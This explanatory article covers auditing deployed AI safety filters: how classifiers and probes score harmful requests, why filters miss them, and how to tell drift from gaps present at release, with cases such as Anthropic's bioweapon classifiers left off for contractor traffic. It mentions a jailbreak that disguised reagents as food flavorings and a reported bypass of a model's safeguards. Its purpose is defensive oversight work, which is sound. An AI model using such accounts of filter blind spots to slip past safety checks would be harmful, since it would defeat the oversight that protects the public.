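# Auditing deployed AI safety filters: telling drift from failures present at release

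## What is a safety filter, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A safety filter is software that checks the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks or flags the harmful ones. AI companies use filters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not work well enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model complies anyway. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts against one model succeeded 86% of the time without a filter and 4.4% of the time with one. A filter is usually one of several safeguards. OpenAI combines its filters with the model's trained refusals and offline detection of misuse, so a request that gets past the filter may still get no useful answer.

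Sooner or later someone finds a harmful request that a filter in daily use lets through. The filter may have become worse since its release, which is called drift, or it may have had this gap on release day, which is called a pre-existing failure. An auditor has to work out which of these happened, even though the miss looks the same in both cases.

### The parts of a filter

The core of a filter is a classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's request and an output classifier scores the answer. Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one of each, and the output classifier scored the answer while the model was still writing it. Scoring the request and the answer separately left a gap, because attackers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, and an answer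 about flavorings looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request.

A probe is a very small classifier that a company trains on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each word or fragment of a word as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and averages the result over the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the remaining steps at Google, where a function converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 and the system steps in if the score is above a threshold. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, since the model has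 to compute its activations anyway. But each probe is tied to one model, so if the company replaces that model, the probe receives numbers unlike the ones it was trained on.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier release. A common way to choose the threshold is to decide how many ordinary requests the filter may refuse. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This method doesn't set a target for the share of harmful requests that gets through.

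Most large filters chain several classifiers together to save money. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a linear probe scored every exchange. During a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to a larger classifier. For those, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score: text below the lower one passes, text above the upper one counts as harmful, and a full language model classifies anything in between. Chaining classifiers adds places where a miss can start, because a harmful request with a low probe score never reaches the better classifier.

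Developers handle high scores differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that run on the model's activations and pause the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. When a request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model.

Finally, there are the settings that determine which traffic (the requests and answers in actual use) the filter checks. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company's slower safety model assesses only the content that smaller, faster classifiers select, sometimes asynchronously so that users need not wait. Some accounts bypass a filter by design. When SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned off its biological filter for the testers. An auditor who examines only the classifier will not find misses caused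 by these settings.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how well a filter does. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. With invented counts:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Here the miss rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the false-positive rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. These two rates at the threshold in use are the filter's operating point.

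The rows of this table are known only in a test, where somebody has labeled each item. In live service, the company knows only the column totals, which are 270 blocked items and 9,930 passed items. Staff can inspect the blocked items, but the 30 misses are somewhere among the passed ones. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that harmful items a classifier misses are counted as passed traffic and leave the number of blocks unchanged. A new kind of attack can therefore get through for months without changing the number of blocks, which is the easiest figure to watch.

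A filter's miss rate can also vary widely with the set of harmful items used to test it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier published by Meta, missed 15% of one curated set of violations but 46% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions to hijack an AI agent. The false-positive rates were almost the same, at 9% and 10%. So a release document that gives a single miss rate is of limited use to an auditor unless it also describes the test items.

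Researchers often report a different figure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means that every harmful item outscores every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers but is a drawback for an audit.

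Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores above 0.65. Two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.7, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, so the filter makes no errors and AUROC is 1. Now an update lowers every score by 0.1. The order is unchanged, so AUROC is still 1, but the second harmful request now scores 0.6 and gets through, which raises the miss rate from zero to one half. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, make this argument about false positives, which can multiply while AUROC stays the same. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed filter got worse therefore needs its error rates at the operating point, the threshold actually in use. AUROC is still useful afterwards, because a high value suggests that moving the threshold may be enough to fix the filter.

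### Five explanations for a newly found miss

A single miss may need no special explanation. If a filter had a 15% miss rate at release, it will keep missing some harmful requests, so one more miss is not evidence of change. An explanation is needed when a whole kind of harmful request gets through, or when the miss rate in a new test is well above the one on record. There are then five possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

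- The failure was there at release. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against bioweapons help in May 2025, and until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
- Someone changed a component. A company replaces its language model with a newer version and leaves the old probe and the old threshold in place.
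- The traffic changed while the filter did not. A filter built for short questions starts to receive entire codebases, because the company has raised the limit on input length.
- The rule on what counts as harmful changed. A company decides that an assistant's mere promise to help with a crime is now a violation, and answers that the filter used to pass correctly become misses.
- The measurement changed. An auditor repeats the release test with a stricter grader, meaning the person or model that decides whether each item was harmful, and counts more misses from identical verdicts.

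Only a change in a filter's components or traffic counts as drift. A changed component does not always make a filter laxer. Shire and Kim say a filter fails closed when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles after an update. They say it fails open when that share drops to half its earlier level or less, because the filter is then more permissive than its owner intended.

When the rule changes, the standard moves but the filter behaves as it did before, so the resulting misses are not decay. The promise-to-help example comes from an experiment by Sandoval and Topcu, who added such a clause to a written policy and tested three existing classifiers, two of which had not been trained on it. On one dataset, those two had a catch rate about twelve percentage points lower for content the new clause prohibited than for content their training had covered.

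Standards can also change without anyone editing a policy. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it gives an attacker beyond what other tools available at the time provide. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021 would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

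Companies routinely change how they measure safety. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so the new scores should not generally be compared with those in older documents. Those scores are for the model without its filters, but the same problem applies to filters. In the same card, OpenAI merges two former test categories, hate and harassment, into one. Comparing the merged score with last year's harassment score could show a decline or an improvement that never happened.

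A filter's rules and components can also change together. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. If a biology question triggered the filter in July and passes in September, the company may have meant to allow it, or the retrained classifier may have made a new mistake. The auditor has to check the question against the new rules to find out which.

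### Old weakness, new exposure

Failures caused by changed traffic are harder to classify. A filter that hasn't changed should give the same verdict on the same input, so it would have missed today's missed requests on release day too, if anyone had sent them. In that sense, the misses are pre-existing failures. But the change in traffic has also raised the filter's miss rate since release, which is drift. Both descriptions are correct, so there is no need to argue over which one is right.

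It is better to separate a filter's weakness, which is its miss rate on a given kind of harmful input, from its exposure, which is how much of that kind it receives. The overall miss rate is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share of the harmful traffic times the miss rate on that kind. Take the two Llama-Guard figures, 46% for hijacking attempts and 15% for other harmful inputs, and suppose that hijacking attempts make up a tenth of the harmful traffic. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 46%, or about 18%. If hijacking attempts grow to half of the harmful traffic, the overall miss rate rises to about 31%, even though the miss rate on each kind is unchanged.

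Kramár and colleagues found a weakness of this sort in the laboratory: probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. A company that released such a probe would have the problem from the first day, though it would do little damage until long inputs began to arrive. The first weeks of Claude Fable 5 are a case from practice. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. By June 12 the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards. Three days leave little room for drift, so the weakness was very probably there at release, and what had changed was that somebody knew how to use it. (By Anthropic's account it was a minor one, which gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.)

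An audit should report both the weakness and users' exposure to it, each with its own date. Reporting only that the weakness is old suggests that harm has been going on since release, when perhaps nobody sent a request that triggered it until last month. Reporting only that the traffic changed understates the release test's shortcomings if the testers could easily have included a few long inputs. Auditors can date the weakness by running the same inputs through an archived copy of the released filter, but they need the logs to date the exposure.

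### Why the answer matters

The repair depends on whether the filter drifted or the failure was present at release. If a changed component caused the miss, the company can often roll the change back or reset the threshold. Rolling back doesn't fix a failure that was present at release, because the old version has the same gap. Anthropic had no better version of Fable 5's filter to return to, so it trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Those extra flags are worth accepting to fix a real weakness, but not if only the grader changed, because then the fault is in the test.

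The type of failure also determines how far back to search the logs for past harm. If a component changed, the search can start on the day of the change. If the failure was present at release, the search has to start there, which may mean covering many months of traffic. If the filter was exposed to a new kind of input, the search starts when that input first appeared. It is easy to search too narrowly. After incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and, in July 2026, described three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million. No filter was involved in that case, but an auditor who dates a filter's failure too late will also leave out relevant transcripts.

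The type of failure also affects what we can conclude about the release test. A pre-existing failure on a kind of input that was common at the time means that the test had a gap, and every other filter that passed it is now suspect. If a component changed, the test may have been good, and the fault is that nobody reran it after the update. New exposure is harder to judge because it depends on whether the testers could reasonably have expected the new inputs, and people will disagree about that.

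## How can a re-test show whether a failure is new or old?

The basic method is to run the same input through the current filter and an archived copy of the released version, then compare the verdicts. This only works if someone kept a copy, and an auditor outside the company may have to rely on weaker evidence.

### Test the filter as found

The first step is an as-found test, which means testing the filter before anyone repairs or adjusts it. If engineers respond to a dangerous miss by lowering the threshold or retraining the classifier, the running filter is no longer the one that produced the miss. When waiting is unsafe, they can save a copy of the running system before fixing it and let the auditor test the copy.

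A re-test has to cover the system that users actually reach. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how staff can miss a bug by testing a slightly different one. In March and April 2026, users complained that the company's coding tool had become worse. One cause was a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Staff could not reproduce the bug at first, partly because an unrelated change in how the tool displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. An auditor who tests a safety filter from a staff account or on a clean test server could be misled in the same way.

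The auditor should also send the failing input several times and record both the score and the verdict each time. Language models can respond differently to the same input even at settings meant to make them deterministic, because small rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version of a program. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) explains that when a flaky test passes before a change and fails after it, this does not show that the change broke anything. Suppose today's filter misses a request in six runs out of ten. If the released filter catches that request in a single run, this is weak evidence that the filter has changed, because today's filter also catches it in four runs out of ten.

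### Replay the input on the released version

Next, the auditor sends the failing input to the archived release version, a runnable copy of the filter and the model it reads, with the thresholds and settings used at release. The input must include the whole conversation, formatted as the live system formats it. If the archived version misses the input on every run, the failure was present at release. If the archived version catches it on every run and today's filter does not, a component has changed. Mixed results usually mean that the score is close to the threshold, in which case a single input cannot show whether the failure is new.

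Even a clear re-test result applies only to the input tested. An update can improve a filter overall and still make some correct verdicts wrong. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied a similar task, asking five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 to label online comments as toxic or not. They treated each switch from an older model to a newer one as an update. On average, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of cases where an update improved overall accuracy, at least one previously correct label became wrong. Since a new miss can appear even when the filter has improved, the auditor needs to test a set of similar inputs to find out whether this kind of request has become a problem.

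*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a re-test of a filter that the Shenzhen security firm Sangfor put into service on March 30, 2026. The filter let through requests for help with gambling. The researchers collected a test set of these requests from live traffic, together with harmless ones on the same subject, and ran the release version on it. It caught 42.58% of the harmful requests. Its training had not covered gambling, so this failure was present at release. The next three updates dealt with other threats and raised the filter's combined score for misses and false alarms only from 52 to between 55 and 60 out of 100. The fourth update included gambling examples and scored 98.6.

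The 57% may overstate the filter's true miss rate for gambling. The researchers chose this topic because the filter was letting such requests through, and the true rate was lower if their test set favored requests the filter had missed. The extreme case is a test set built entirely from the current filter's misses. The current filter then has a miss rate of 100% by construction, and any other version looks better. An auditor can avoid this by picking requests from the traffic without looking at the filter's verdicts.

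### Two versions and two test sets

A fuller comparison uses the test set from release, A, and a new set drawn from recent traffic, B. The auditor runs both versions of the filter on both sets. Here are invented miss rates:

| | Old set A | New set B |
|---|---|---|
| Released filter (f0) | 4% | 9% |
| Current filter (f1) | 5% | 12% |

Someone who had only the release report and a fresh test of the current filter would see 4% and 12%, and might conclude that the filter had become three times as leaky. The other two cells show how much of this 8-point rise comes from the filter. Write M(f, T) for the miss rate of filter f on test set T. Then

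M(f1, B) − M(f0, A) = [M(f1, B) − M(f0, B)] + [M(f0, B) − M(f0, A)]

The first bracket compares two filters on the same inputs, so it gives the filter effect. The second gives the input effect by comparing two sets of inputs on the same filter. The equation always holds because the two M(f0, B) terms cancel. In the example, the filter accounts for 12 − 9 = 3 points and the inputs for 9 − 4 = 5.

The calculation can also use the new filter's result on the old set. The filter effect is then only 5 − 4 = 1 point, and the inputs account for 12 − 5 = 7. Both calculations are correct and add up to 8, but they split the total differently because the change to the filter did more damage on the new inputs than on the old ones. For example, an update that makes the filter read only the first few pages of each request would cause almost no extra misses on a test set of short questions, but many on a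 set of long documents. Those extra misses require both the update and the long documents, so there is no single correct way to divide them between the two.

Rolling the filter back would lower the miss rate on today's traffic by 3 points. Repeating the release test after the update would have shown a filter effect of only 1 point, which helps to explain why nobody noticed it. An audit report should therefore give all four miss rates. It should also state that the released filter already missed 9% of set B, so a rollback would leave most of the current misses in place.

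*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces this way of splitting a difference to econometrics, where the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is used to explain disparities. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a fall in a model's performance into a similar sum, but adds an intermediate population of inputs shared by the old and new settings so that it can compare error rates on the same inputs. The usual way to get a single number for each cause is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders of making the changes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a performance change among several shifts in the data. In the example, it attributes (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points to the filter and (5 + 7)/2 = 6 to the inputs. This division is fair, but the original figures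 are more useful for deciding about a rollback.

All four cells must also use the same grader and the same written policy. Suppose the release report gave a miss rate of 2% on set A, but regrading the same verdicts with today's stricter grader gives 4%. The change in grading then accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points between the reported rate and today's 12%, and the auditor should list those 2 points separately before dividing up the other 8.

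### Is the difference larger than chance?

A gap between 9% and 12% could be luck. To check, the auditor goes through set B item by item. Suppose it contains 1,000 harmful items:

| | Current filter catches | Current filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Released filter catches | 870 | 40 |
| Released filter misses | 10 | 80 |

The current filter misses 80 + 40 = 120 items and the released one misses 80 + 10 = 90, which gives the 12% and 9% from before. The two filters agree on 950 items, so only the other 50 can show which one is worse. If neither were worse, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect a split near 25 to 25 instead of the actual 40 to 10.

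McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (40 − 10)²/50 = 18. If the filters were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 18 is strong evidence that the current filter is worse on set B. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of the test for checking whether a language model has declined. Here, that version gives the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least 40 times in 50 throws, which is about 1 in 84,000.

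It's important to compare the filters item by item, because some requests are hard for any filter and pairing the results removes that source of noise. If the auditor treated the 9% and the 12% as results from two unrelated samples, the comparable figure would be about 4.8 instead of 18, only just past the usual limit. For typical comparisons between a model and its compressed version, Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so real declines look like noise.

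This also shows why it isn't enough to keep only the overall rates from release. Suppose set A also has 1,000 items, and the misses rise from 40 to 50. If the current filter misses the same 40 items plus 10 others, the test gives 10²/10 = 10, which is good evidence of a decline. If it catches all 40 and misses 50 different ones, the test gives 10²/90, or about 1.1, which is little evidence of a decline. The overall rates are 4% and 5% in both cases, so an auditor needs the results for individual items to tell them apart.

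The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on 25,282 questions in mathematics, reasoning and other subjects. Repeating the run changed the marks on 1.3% of the questions. Using different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, or an older type of processor changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the test rightly raised no alarm. They also compared two versions of the model that computed with less precise numbers. These changed similar shares of the marks, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had clearly lost accuracy, by 0.79 points, and the test flagged it. The percentages come from exam questions and will not carry over to filters, but the warning about counting changed verdicts still applies.

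To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to change. On one exam of about 12,000 questions, 5,604 never changed in ten deliberately noisy runs, and the remaining questions still showed most of the changes caused by compression. This is a sensible way to test a compressed model, but it is risky when the model has been replaced. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 63.8% of the labels that went wrong after a switch of models were on comments where the model had given the same label in all 20 trial runs. An auditor should therefore keep the items that seem unlikely to change when re-testing after a change of model.

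The auditor should also run the comparison separately for each kind of harm. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, Ma and colleagues found that 90% of the newly wrong labels were on toxic discussions, although these made up only 42.5% of the set. For a filter, those are new misses, and the total number of correct verdicts may not reveal them if the filter has improved on harmless items. But testing many categories makes it more likely that at least one will look alarming by chance. One remedy, from Kübler and colleagues, is to take the category with the most striking decline and calculate how often the worst of that many categories would look as bad by chance. This works better than pooling all items when an update has damaged only one category, but worse when the damage is spread evenly. The size of the change the auditor wants to detect determines how many items each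 category needs and how much the grader's own mistakes matter.

### Find the change responsible

If the filter effect is real, the next step is to find the change that caused it. One way is to restore the old components one at a time (the model, the classifier, the threshold, a prompt, a routing rule) and repeat the test after each swap. Anthropic did something similar with its coding tool's instructions. Staff removed one line after another and ran a broader set of tests than they had before the release. One test showed a 3% drop that several weeks of earlier testing had not revealed, and the company withdrew an instruction that limited the length of the model's messages. The instruction was the last of three harmful changes in March and April. Each affected different users at different times, so to outsiders the product seemed to get worse in no particular pattern.

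The order in which parts are replaced matters here too. A company may install a classifier that gives lower scores and lower the threshold to match. If the auditor restores only the old threshold, the miss rate rises sharply, even though the two changes work well together. *DAAF* (2026), which traces the failures of AI agents to their parts, treats changes that cannot be separated as a single unit and replaces the remaining parts in varying orders. Four parts can be replaced in 24 orders but form only 16 combinations of old and new, so an auditor can test every combination. Ten parts form 1,024, so the auditor will have to choose which to test.

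Switching a component off is a poor substitute for restoring its old version. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show this with BARBICAN, a gateway they helped to develop that screens the requests AI systems send to outside tools. It passes borderline cases to a small classifier and blocks whatever remains unresolved. In a test on 25,000 prompts, turning the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what happened to the cases it would have judged. When they instead left everything in place and held the classifier's verdict fixed, the verdict could change at most 152 decisions, all on attacks. In their survey of 19 layered defenses, the value of a stage had been measured by removing or isolating parts in 16, but what happened to the removed stage's inputs was fully explained in only one.

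In the same experiment, BARBICAN's classifier had a fault, a wrong setting in the step that cuts text into pieces for the model. Neither correcting it nor installing a much stronger classifier changed the gateway's decisions much, because other rules decided most of those cases. An auditor who finds a broken part therefore has to repair it and check that the misses go away before concluding that it caused them.

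When the change log is long, searching it by halves is quicker. The auditor starts with a version known to work and a later one known to fail, then tests a version midway between them. If that version fails, the cause is in the earlier half of the log; otherwise, it is in the later half. Each test halves the remaining changes, so six tests can search 64 changes. Git, the version-tracking program most developers use, has a command for this called bisect. Each test can take substantial resources in a large system, so *BISCEPTER* (2026) estimates how likely each change is to be the cause and splits the log so that each side has half the remaining likelihood, rather than half the remaining changes. For a filter, replacing the underlying model would get far more weight than changing the layout of a log file.

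A single wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half of the versions, so testing each version on a set of inputs is safer than relying on one input whose result varies between runs. The search is also reliable only if one change caused the failure and the failure stayed afterwards. If five updates each added half a percentage point to the miss rate, the search may stop at one of them and leave the other four undiscovered.

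The change that a re-test identifies may only have exposed an older fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two examples, both involving faults that lowered the quality of its models' answers. In the first, a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 sent about 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its machines greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Someone looking for the date when quality collapsed would have settled on August 29 and blamed a change that was harmless in itself.

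The second example begins in December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes made a model drop the most probable next word. On August 26, 2025, engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable words. A search by halves would have correctly identified the August rewrite as the change that made the answers worse, but the fault was older. If this happens in a filter, the auditor should report both the date of the fault and the date of the change that exposed it, just as for a weakness and users' exposure to it.

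### What to keep from release

All these steps depend on the baseline record, the material the company keeps from release for comparison with later tests. The table lists what the record should contain and what an auditor can still do if an item is missing.

| Item to keep | Why it is needed | What is still possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runnable copies of the filter and the model it reads | To replay new inputs on the released version | Run the old test items on the current filter and compare with the stored results. This can reveal a change on old kinds of input, but cannot show how the released filter would have handled a new kind. |
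| Thresholds | To turn scores into verdicts | Compare how well the two versions rank harmful items above harmless ones. The miss rate at release remains unknown unless someone stored the verdicts. |
| Settings, including prompts, routing rules and hardware | To rebuild the whole system | Compare the classifiers alone. A miss caused by routing will not show up. |
| A map of which traffic the filter covers, with dates | To tell a wrong verdict from a request that nobody checked | Look for a score in the logs. A score proves that the filter saw the request, while a missing score may only mean a missing log entry. |
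| Test items, with a score for each | To run the paired test | If only the scores are missing, run the items again on the archived version. If only overall rates survive, a small decline will look like chance. |
| The grader's version | To apply one standard to both versions | Grade the results of both versions again with today's grader. |
| The written policy | To separate rule changes from errors | Use only items that would be harmful under any plausible version of the rules. |
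| Known failures | To show what the company knew at release | Replay can still show that the failure is old, but not whether anyone knew about it. |

The runnable copies are the hardest to replace, because even if the company can retrain the old filter from stored data and code, the result will only resemble the original. Old traffic logs are the next best evidence. If they show similar harmful requests passing the filter in the first week after release, the failure is probably old. If the logs contain no such requests, the auditor can't tell whether the filter had the weakness then.

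Published release documents contain much less than this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that developers can use in their own products. It gives a dated version name, defines 13 categories of harmful content, and reports a score for each category that summarizes performance over all thresholds, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It doesn't include thresholds, miss rates or results for individual test items. An auditor could use it to establish what the categories meant in September 2024, but not to calculate the miss rate at the threshold in use.

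Developers who build on this filter need their own record of which model produced each score. OpenAI says in its guide to the service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Its code examples request the filter under a name that ends in "latest". A developer who blocks everything above 0.7 and logs only that name will not be able to tell a year later which model produced a given score. *DAAF* addresses this by storing, for every part, a version number and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

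Researchers lose parts of their baseline too. Shire and Kim could not measure false alarms for one pair of models because they had already removed a model from their storage. For another pair, they found that the updated system flagged safe prompts 2.7 times as often, but they had run the old and new models on different types of graphics processor. They estimated the effect of the hardware from a separate control on a different model. These gaps appeared within a single research project, so a company that wants to compare versions years apart will have to archive them on purpose.

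*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives a good example of how to store the record. It describes a small language model that is retrained repeatedly. Each release comes with a manifest that lists the model, its predecessor, the training data and settings, and the full results of the tests it had to pass. Nobody can overwrite a release. The live system follows a pointer to one release, so rolling back means moving the pointer to the predecessor.

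### Test every update before it goes live

With a baseline record, a company can compare the old and new versions before each update instead of waiting for someone to find a miss. An update gate is a check that blocks a new version unless it passes set tests. Many of these tests come from a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs that the company reruns after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes including past failures in the set and running it whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the documents behind a product change significantly. Weaker refusals are one of the things to check for.

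In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) designed a gate that tests model updates for companies that depend on someone else's model and may not be told when it changes. The company first writes down its requirements in a "production contract". It sorts its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and records the model's name and the time. If any category falls below its limit, the gate stops the update for review, even if the average is good. Their example is a coding assistant. For a filter, the contract could set a maximum miss rate for each kind of harm.

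Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Prompts that asked for structured data got worse with some newer models, while database and login code stayed stable. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. They suspect the provider silently changed something. With three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could also explain the failure, and they list telling a changed model from normal variation as an unsolved problem. They say they chose their limits by intuition. The trial shows that such a gate is workable, but not how often it would catch a real decline or raise a false alarm.

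In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring, for each update, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. In the McNemar example, this share would be 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. It would also be 5% if the disagreements had split 25 to 25, so it cannot show whether the new version is worse. Abbas and colleagues present it only as a way to find requests that someone should inspect, and they note that it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. They would run every update on both a fixed regression set and a fresh set of shifted inputs, which correspond to columns A and B above.

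The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* does test the direction of change. A new version must beat the current one in an exact paired test, and it may lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy on the test set of any earlier release. The gate counts each family of related test items once. Filter tests need this rule too, because twenty rewordings of one harmful request tend to pass or fail together, and without it the paired test would count them as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

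Sangfor's gate can miss a gradual decline. An updated filter must score at least 95 on the new threat and may score at most 5 points lower than the previous version on earlier threats. Five updates in a row could each lose 4 points on the same earlier threat and still pass, leaving the filter 20 points worse on it. The six updates that Ming and colleagues report show no such decline, probably because Sangfor trains each version from scratch on examples kept from all earlier rounds. A company can catch such a decline with little extra work by also comparing each update with the originally released version.

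A gate can be faulty too, and the direct way to check is to give it a version known to be bad. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this by removing key safety constraints from a system that processes support tickets. Policy compliance fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the gate rejected the version on both datasets. It also rejected a subtler version with faulty routing that lowered compliance by only 8 and 2 points. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose a similar check for filters with several stages, which replaces one stage's verdicts with a constant. If the test results stay the same, the gate would let an update through even if that stage failed completely.

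## How do failures present at release go unnoticed?

Re-tests and update gates send test items to the filter, so they can't reveal that some users' requests never reach it. A filter may also receive every request but return no usable score, or it may have passed a release test that was too small to expose a weakness. These failures exist from the first day, and a later test that copies the release test misses them for the same reasons.

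### Anthropic's contractor platforms

The best-documented case is at Anthropic, which pays people, many of them through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on this traffic. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted these people, and many had no screening that could have stopped even a low-level attacker. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer, who is paid to try to make a model misbehave.

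The failure came from a single marker that Anthropic used for internal traffic, which the vendors' traffic also carried. The marker switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. If it had switched off only the blocking, the logs would have filled up with flagged requests from contractors, and someone might have asked why these had gone through. Without the logging, the platforms looked the same as platforms where nobody asked about weapons.

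Once Anthropic knew about the failure, it was easy to date. The gap began in May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, so there was no earlier period in which the classifiers had covered the contractors. It lasted until April 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) puts the discovery after the company's previous risk report, published in February, but neither Clubic nor The Next Web describes what led to the discovery.

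Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to read everything the humans had written during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, together with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

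Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that real help towards a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure, since an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. The search's reliability also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed, and neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions a check of the transcripts it did not flag.

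The search was possible only because eleven months of transcripts had survived. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from customers of its most capable models for 30 days, and that it has so far kept none for some customers by arrangement. If the same gap had opened in that traffic, the company could have searched at most about a month of it.

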